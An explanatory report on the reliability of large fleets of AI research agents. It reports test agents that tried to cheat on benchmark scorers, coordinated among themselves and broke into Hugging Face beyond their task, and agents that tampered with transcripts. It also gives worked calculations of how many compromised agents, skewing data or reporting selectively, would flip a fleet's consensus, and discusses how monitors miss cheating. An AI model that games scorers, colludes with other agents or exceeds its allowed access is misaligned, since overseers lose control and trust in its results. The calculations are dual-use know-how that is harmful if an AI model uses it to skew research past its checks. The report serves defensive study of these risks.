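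Anthropic also disclosed that in one week in July, safety work received about 6 per cent of its compute for AI research, and about 12 per cent of the compute for research that AI itself carried out. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, the company considers these figures conservative because it counted work as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

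### How a fault can reach some instances and not others

An instance can become biased without an attacker. The table shows how far different faults would spread in Chen and colleagues' fleet, judging by its design. (They did not test these faults.)

| Where the fault is | Researchers it reaches | How it would appear to the others |
|---|---|---|
| One agent's memory file | One of five | A colleague who keeps making the same mistake |
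| A tool that one agent uses | One of five | A colleague with skewed data |
| An entry in the shared survey | Everyone who reads it | An established finding |
| The librarians' model | All five, through the survey | A slant in the literature |
| A differently trained variant | Only the copies that run it | Several colleagues with the same leaning |
| The evaluator | All five | Nothing unusual |
| The weights of the researchers' model | All five | Nothing unusual |

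Contaminated memory can outlast the session that produced it. Each researcher in this fleet starts every attempt afresh and relies on a file that records what it has tried and how it scored. A false entry in that file would mislead the same agent repeatedly, while the other four agents' files stayed accurate. But the researchers can also add entries to the shared survey, so one agent's mistake can become background reading for all of them. The survey is a hub in the sense used earlier, though it is a document and not an agent.

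A faulty tool can cause an honest instance to skew the data. In the training example, suppose five of the 100 instances run an outdated version of the test software that undercounts the new method's successes. They report all their results, but the errors all make the new method look worse. Comparing results by software version would expose the problem if the logs record which version each instance used.

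All instances of a model variant or second model can share the same bias. If a laboratory runs 80 copies of one model and 20 of a version with extra training, a preference from that training will appear in all 20. A different model may also fill just a few important roles. The librarians in Chen and colleagues' fleet run no experiments, but they decide which methods the researchers read about first. The researchers can search the web themselves, which limits the librarians' influence.

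### When every copy has the flaw

A flaw in the shared weights reaches every copy, so there is no honest majority to outvote it. The break-even shares in the earlier simulations depend on honest evidence from other agents, which is missing here. If all 100 instances undercount the new method's successes in the same way, adding instances will only make the wrong answer look more certain. Learning which colleagues to trust, as the doctors in the drug company simulation did, won't help either, because no colleague's results stand out.

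Reviewers can have the same flaw. In Chen and colleagues' fleet, the monitor that approves code runs on Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the research agents. The benchmarks are more independent because some score answers by fixed rules, although others rely on a language model's judgement.

### Seven hundred agents join an attack

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes a large group of agents that changed direction together, although nobody had planted a compromised minority among them.

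OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant them to work in isolation. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents looking for a way to cheat, usually because they had one of these tasks, discovered that they could exchange messages. About 1,200 agents eventually used the resulting message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

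The agents ran on more than one model, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal OpenAI model, which was the main one involved. The same company had trained them, and many faced the same impossible situation. Like a faulty tool, the broken tasks gave some agents a reason to cheat that the others didn't have.

The attack grew out of a shared project to learn how the benchmark scored its tasks. One agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems. After a second agent reproduced it and posted the details, hundreds of others stopped their current work and joined in. Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours soon took part. They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but they expected it to help the group and were generally inclined to help their peers.

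One agent had become an important coordinator, sending about 10 per cent of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Wijk and colleagues traced at least one assignment back to it in nine of 30 randomly chosen agent records. But the agents it directed already shared its goal, so the incident cannot be used to estimate how many committed agents it takes to convert an honest population. A high rate of joining would be expected whether the agents influenced each other or would each have made the same choice alone.

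The agents in this incident also reached a mistaken consensus that the scorer would check how they had arrived at their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had not implemented that check, yet the agents spent most of their effort before the attack trying to get around it. They had taken this belief from a paper about the benchmark and passed it on to newcomers. As in the bandit model, agents that expected an option to fail had little reason to try it.

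Tests of single agents may not predict this kind of behaviour. In Anthropic's study *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents did.

### How alike the copies are

Copies of a model need not make identical mistakes, because they read different things and their outputs vary at random. What matters is the correlation between their errors, ρ, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If every pair of n instances has the same correlation, the average of their judgements is as reliable as the average from this many independent instances:

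effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.3, 100 instances are worth about 3.3 independent ones. A fleet of 30,000 would be worth hardly any more.

The studies of real fleets measured how often agents chose the same approach, not ρ. In Chen and colleagues' fleet, 98 per cent of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95 per cent of those for reducing power seeking trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. The shared literature probably explains some of this. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent idea both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without it. On two faults, the agents also switched together to a different type of training once it scored better.

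Assigning each agent its own starting point may reduce the similarity. When Wen and colleagues gave their nine agents no directions, the agents soon concentrated on a few ideas. With nine different directions, they kept exploring more widely, improved faster and reached a higher score. Chen and colleagues, however, saw no benefit from giving five agents different ideas that came from human researchers. The two studies used different problems and different versions of Claude, so it isn't clear which result is more typical. Separate directions also help security because a flaw in one method won't affect every result, but they can't remove a preference in the model's weights.

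Two copies can choose the same method and still misread its results in different ways, and neither study measured how often copies got the same question wrong. Dhayalkar's experiments come closer to measuring shared errors. Copies of one model drifted together towards false claims, but the models were small and judged the claims without evidence.

In Chen and colleagues' results, the best method for each of the ten faults also lowered the target model's score on a test of following instructions as a side effect. Five of the drops were between 9.5 and 12 points. Scores fell in all ten separate searches and on all five target models, which suggests that the agents' methods had a common weakness.

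### Whether reviewers notice flawed results

The automatic check in Chen and colleagues' fleet passed all ten of those methods. It rejects a method only if the uncertainty range for the trained model's score is entirely below the range for the untrained model's score. With 200 test prompts, that requires a drop of more than roughly 11 to 13 points.

Taken together, the results look different because all ten scores fell. If the methods had no real effect, each score would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all ten would fall about once in a thousand attempts. The true odds are less extreme because the runs used the same prompts and some shared an untrained model, but the pattern is still hard to dismiss. Chen and colleagues report it themselves and say that the check rules out a collapse in capability but not a smaller loss.

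People can at least re-examine a benchmark score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much alignment research depends instead on judgements that are hard to supervise, so it can contain systematic errors that both people and agents miss. The laboratory would then be confident in an unsafe model. The paper assumes no sabotage and doesn't estimate how common such errors are. Chen and colleagues chose faults with public benchmarks partly to avoid this problem.

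The number of cases a monitor catches is weak evidence of how many it misses. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged 2.4 per cent of methods, but nobody knows the true rate of cheating in that fleet. They note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection, so an agent determined to avoid it might be harder to catch.

Past software failures give a better idea of what a reviewer misses, because engineers know which changes caused them. At Anthropic, a Claude reviewer now checks every code change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, a test on old code showed that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. The checks at the time had missed all of those bugs, so catching a third is an improvement. Unlike those bugs, however, a slightly biased comparison of two training methods may never cause a visible incident.

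Agents can also check a study by rerunning it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Models succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and had almost no room left to improve 15 months later. Rerunning a study would expose a data skewer that reported numbers its code didn't produce, but not a poor choice of method such as the quick keyword check for refusals.

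People who investigate a large fleet may have to rely on other agents to read its records. Wijk and colleagues spent roughly $400,000 in computing credits on having AI agents analyse about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, and they describe those agents as often unreliable. One automated search found 96 transcripts that agents had clearly tampered with, but it missed several others that the investigators knew about. Estimates of how many agents had shown an interest in tampering ranged from 20 per cent to about 50 per cent, depending on how strictly the search defined interest.

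Wen and colleagues tested one of their fleet's best ideas by applying it to Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems. The score rose by half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. They suspect that they adapted the idea badly, and they left several other ways of applying it untested. A laboratory with such a result would have to work out whether the original finding was wrong, held only for the models and data in the first experiments, or was sound but poorly adapted to the new setting.

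## How many of a thousand research agents: a worked calculation

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 research agents compare its standard training method with a new one. The set-up is the same as in the example with 100 instances, except that the new method is better by only one percentage point. An attacker wants the agents to reject the new method.

No published study seems to estimate how many compromised agents it would take to shift the consensus in a fleet of AI researchers. The figures below are therefore calculated for an invented case, using formulas from the earlier simulations. Only the shares for agents that copy each other come directly from an experiment.

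### The assumptions

- The standard method succeeds in 50 per cent of training runs, and everyone knows this. The new method succeeds in 51 per cent.
- In each round, every agent makes 100 runs of the new method. Honest agents report all of them.
- Every agent reads every report, takes it at face value and counts it once.
- Honest agents make no shared mistakes. Their results differ only by chance.
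- Compromised agents get as many runs as everyone else, and nobody catches them.
- The fleet rejects the new method if the pooled success rate falls below 50 per cent.

One agent can't settle a question this close, because the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) over its 100 runs is 5 points, five times the gap. Over the fleet's 100,000 runs it is 0.16 points, so an honest fleet would almost never get the answer wrong. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a training run took about 30 minutes on one GPU. At that rate, a single round would take 50,000 GPU-hours, so a real fleet would probably make fewer runs, and chance would matter more than it does here.

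### The number for each kind of attack

| What the compromised agents do | Share of the fleet | Agents out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Skew their data by 3 points | 33.3% | 334 |
| Skew their data by 8 points | 12.5% | 125 |
| Report single runs, failures only | 3.9% | 40 |
| Report batches of 10 runs, unfavourable ones only | 15% | 150 |
| Report batches of 100 runs, unfavourable ones only | 39.5% | 395 |
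| Repeat one position from the hubs | 3% | 30 |
| Repeat one position from random places | 16% | 160 |
| Repeat one position from the places with fewest links | 35% | 350 |
| Write the only summary that people read | – | 1 |
| Run the only remaining tests of the rejected method | – | 1 |

The first two rows use Holman and Bruner's set-up, in which the break-even share is the gap divided by the bias. With a bias of 3 points, skewers report 48 per cent where honest agents report 51, and 334 skewers bring the pooled rate to 49.998 per cent, just below the 50 per cent line. With a bias of 8 points, 125 skewers bring the pooled rate to exactly 50 per cent, and one more changes the fleet's conclusion.

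The attack takes only 40 selective reporters, the kind of agent Weatherall and colleagues modelled, if they can publish runs one at a time. Each makes 100 runs and publishes the 49 or so that fail. Their 1,960 failures outweigh the 1,920 net successes from the 960 honest agents, who each average two more successes than failures. With batches of ten, each selective reporter publishes only three or four batches, containing about 11 net failures, so the attack takes 150 agents. Requiring every report to cover at least 100 runs would raise the number to about 395, nearly ten times as many as with single runs.

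These thresholds are averages, so a smaller group can succeed by chance. After one round, 250 agents with a bias of 3 points would succeed about 6 per cent of the time, 300 agents 26 per cent, and 400 agents 90 per cent. Chance matters less with more data, and after ten rounds 300 agents would succeed only about 2 per cent of the time.

### If the agents copy each other

The three rows for committed agents apply only if the fleet treats its choice of method as a convention, with agents adopting whatever their neighbours say rather than responding only to data. The rows use the median shares that Passaro and colleagues found for different positions in their most uneven network.

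The figure of 30 for hubs is probably too low for a fleet of this size. Passaro and colleagues capped the number of links per agent at the square root of the population, which is 100 for their 10,000 agents but only 31 for 1,000. Smaller hubs take part in fewer conversations, so the attackers would need about 50 of the best-connected positions, instead of 30, to hold the same 16 per cent of link ends. Population size can also matter without any change in the network. In Flint and colleagues' simulations of naming games, the critical share approached a fixed value only as the population grew.

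A fleet might instead show every agent a list of everyone's verdicts, as in the groups that De Marzo and colleagues studied. If the agents have no built-in preference, the formula from that study implies that the attacker needs about 90 of the 1,000 agents when conformity (β) is 1.5, 160 when it is 2 and 240 when it is 3.

### When one agent is enough

If people read only a summary, the agent that writes it can report anything, and the other 999 agents don't affect what readers believe. Even if that agent forwards only the unfavourable reports, a reader who recognises repeats has to read about 600 of the 1,000 originals before the favourable reports offset the unfavourable ones.

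A single agent can also determine the consensus after the others have stopped testing. Suppose the fleet has had a few unlucky rounds, everyone's credence in the new method has fallen to 0.3, and only one agent still tests it. If that agent is honest, its reports raise the others' credence back above 0.5 after about 11 rounds on average. If it skews its data by 3 points, the fleet becomes steadily more certain that it was right to drop the method.

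The attacker has a harder task if the fleet has correctly adopted the new method. Suppose the agents do not already know the standard method's success rate, but estimate it at 50 per cent from 100,000 honest runs. One compromised agent reporting 53 per cent for the standard method would need about 50,000 runs, or 500 rounds, to make that method look better than the new one. The honest agents' next round of tests would then expose the mistake, so the attack matters only if the laboratory makes its decision in that round.

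### Agents that post more than others

So far, every agent has supplied the same amount of evidence. If a compromised agent makes and reports ten times as many runs as an honest one, it counts as ten agents. When k compromised agents each post m times as much as the others, their share of the reports is

mk / (mk + 1,000 − k)

Forty-eight such agents with a bias of 3 points supply the equivalent of 480 reports out of 1,432, slightly more than a third, and so have the same effect as 334 ordinary skewers. The number needed falls to about a seventh rather than a tenth because the extra reports also enlarge the pool. With a bias of 8 points, fifteen agents are enough, and five selective reporters are enough if they publish single runs.

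Agents that copy each other's opinions respond to volume in the same way. Counting each agent's verdict once would fix this. But counting each agent once would waste experimental data, because an honest agent that makes ten times as many runs has ten times as much evidence. A laboratory could avoid the problem by giving every agent the same number of runs, but it would still have to stop agents from reporting the same run several times.

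### What a reader finds in a sample

Most people who use a fleet's work will read only a sample of its reports. Suppose compromised reports have a bias of 5.5 points, which is enough to mislead a reader when they make up more than about 18 per cent of what she reads. If 10 per cent of all reports are compromised, she would reach the right answer by reading everything. But a random sample of ten will include at least two compromised reports 26 per cent of the time, and two are enough to mislead her.

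The table gives the chance that a random sample contains enough compromised reports to tip the reader.

| Reports she reads | 10% of the fleet's reports compromised | 25% of the fleet's reports compromised |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 76% |
| 30 | 7% | 80% |
| 100 | under 1% | 94% |
| All 1,000 | 0% | 100% |

The more reports a reader samples, the more likely she is to reach the fleet's overall verdict. This protects her while the number of compromised agents is below the threshold, but above it, reading more makes her more likely to be wrong. She then has a better chance of being right if she reads ten reports than if she reads them all.

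This calculation leaves out chance error within each report, so it suits reports based on a lot of data. At 100 runs per report, even a sample of ten honest reports would point the wrong way about 26 per cent of the time. With 10 per cent of reports compromised, the figure would be 39 per cent for a sample of ten. For a sample of a hundred it would be 20 per cent, instead of under 1 per cent. The reader therefore needs many reports, each based on a lot of data.

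She also needs to choose the sample at random. The odds in the table would not apply if she took the top of a leaderboard or let one of the agents choose.

If each agent sees only a few of the other agents' reports, some honest agents will by chance see mostly reports from compromised agents, even when the compromised share of the fleet is well below the threshold.

### When honest agents share an error

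The assumption that honest agents make independent errors is probably the least realistic on the list. By the formula for the effective number of independent agents, a correlation of only 0.05 between their errors makes 1,000 agents worth about 20:

1,000 / (1 + 999 × 0.05) ≈ 19.6

The formula comes from survey sampling. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces it to a 1965 book by the statistician Leslie Kish. For any positive correlation r, the effective number cannot exceed 1/r. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives this limit for panels of AI judges. At r = 0.05, the first 100 agents are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and the next 900 add fewer than three.

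Correlation on this scale would be a serious problem even without an attacker. If each agent's estimate has a standard error of 5 points, the average of 20 independent estimates has a standard error of about 1.1 points, slightly more than the gap. The fleet would then reject the better method about 19 per cent of the time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives a formula for majority votes that produces the same figure when each agent votes based on its own 100 runs, and adding agents can't lower that figure.

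Shared error also changes the number of agents an attacker needs. Suppose a flaw in the scoring makes every agent undercount the new method's successes by half a point, which is half the gap. Honest reports then average 50.5 per cent, and agents that skew their reports have to remove only the other half point. The number needed falls from 334 to 167 if each skews its report by 3 points, and from 125 to 63 if each skews it by 8. For selective reporters, it falls from 40 to 20 with single runs, and from 150 to about 78 with batches of ten. If the shared error is as large as the gap, the attacker needs no compromised agents.

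An error in the other direction would help the laboratory. If every agent overcounted the new method's successes by half a point, the attacker would need 500 agents, each biased by 3 points. At r = 0.05, the shared part of the error is typically about 1.1 points. Roughly a third of such fleets would have a shared error of at least half a point against the new method, and the laboratory wouldn't know whether its own fleet was one of them. An error that large would at least halve the number of agents the attacker needs, and could reduce it to zero.

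The true correlation could be well above or below 0.05. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) reports correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 among repeated answers from the same model. At those values, 1,000 agents are equivalent to between one and two independent agents. Experimental results should be less correlated than repeated answers, because each training run in the fleet produces new data, unless a common tool or scoring rule distorts all the results.

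Mixing different models may help less than a laboratory would hope. *Shared Item-Level Error* cites research that found that different models make correlated errors, and that the correlation is stronger among more capable models. It also cites experiments with people in which social influence made estimates converge without making them more accurate. Agents that discuss their conclusions before voting could therefore agree more closely without having more evidence.

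The formula is a simplification. *Cognitive Cells* (2026) calls it the simplest null model and notes that it applies when only the difference between right and wrong answers matters. A choice between two methods meets that condition. In an open-ended task, wrong agents may disagree with each other, so the right answer can win with less than half the votes.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes how a laboratory's overall safety assessment can be badly overconfident even if every research result is correct within its stated uncertainty. This can happen when the laboratory gets the correlations wrong by treating results that share assumptions as independent.

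### What a laboratory could measure

A laboratory could get several of the inputs from ordinary logs, including how many runs each agent makes, how many results it reports and who reads them. A difference between runs made and runs reported would not by itself reveal an attacker. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes an earlier evaluation, InnovationEval, in which agents made many near-identical training runs, submitted only the best result for each dataset, and mentioned the selection in passing or not at all. The laboratory would first need to know how much its agents normally select results, and in which direction.

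To estimate r, the laboratory could give its agents problems it has already solved and see how often they make the same mistakes. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* warns that an ordinary correlation between right-or-wrong scores comes out too low, which would make the agents look more independent of one another than they are.

If the agents respond to each other's verdicts, the laboratory can use records of normal operation to measure how strongly, as Magistrali and Shani did.

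Individual agents that skew their reports are harder to find in a large fleet. A test that wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest reports would flag about 50 of 1,000 honest agents every round. A stricter cut-off of four standard errors would almost eliminate these false alarms. But even if the laboratory pooled each agent's reports across rounds and knew the honest average, an agent with a bias of 3 points would typically take about 45 rounds to reach that cut-off, and one with a bias of 8 points would take seven.

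The laboratory can't measure the gap in advance, because finding it is the fleet's task, but it can choose the smallest gap that would matter to its decision and calculate the thresholds for that. If the new method were five points better instead of one, skewers with a bias of 3 points could never win. Attackers would need 625 skewers with a bias of 8 points, about 560 selective reporters with batches of ten, or 182 selective reporters with single runs. A fleet is therefore easiest to mislead when the methods are nearly equal and the wrong choice does the least harm. This limits the damage to a single decision, but a laboratory that makes hundreds of small choices could lose a point on each.

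The answer depends most on the assumption that every agent keeps testing the new method. If half of the honest agents have stopped, the number of compromised agents needed, when they skew their results by 3 points, falls from 334 to 200. If nine in ten have stopped, it falls to 48. Each honest agent that the attackers persuade to stop makes the next one easier to persuade, until a single compromised agent can keep the fleet at the wrong conclusion. Keeping a fixed share of the agents on each method would prevent this.
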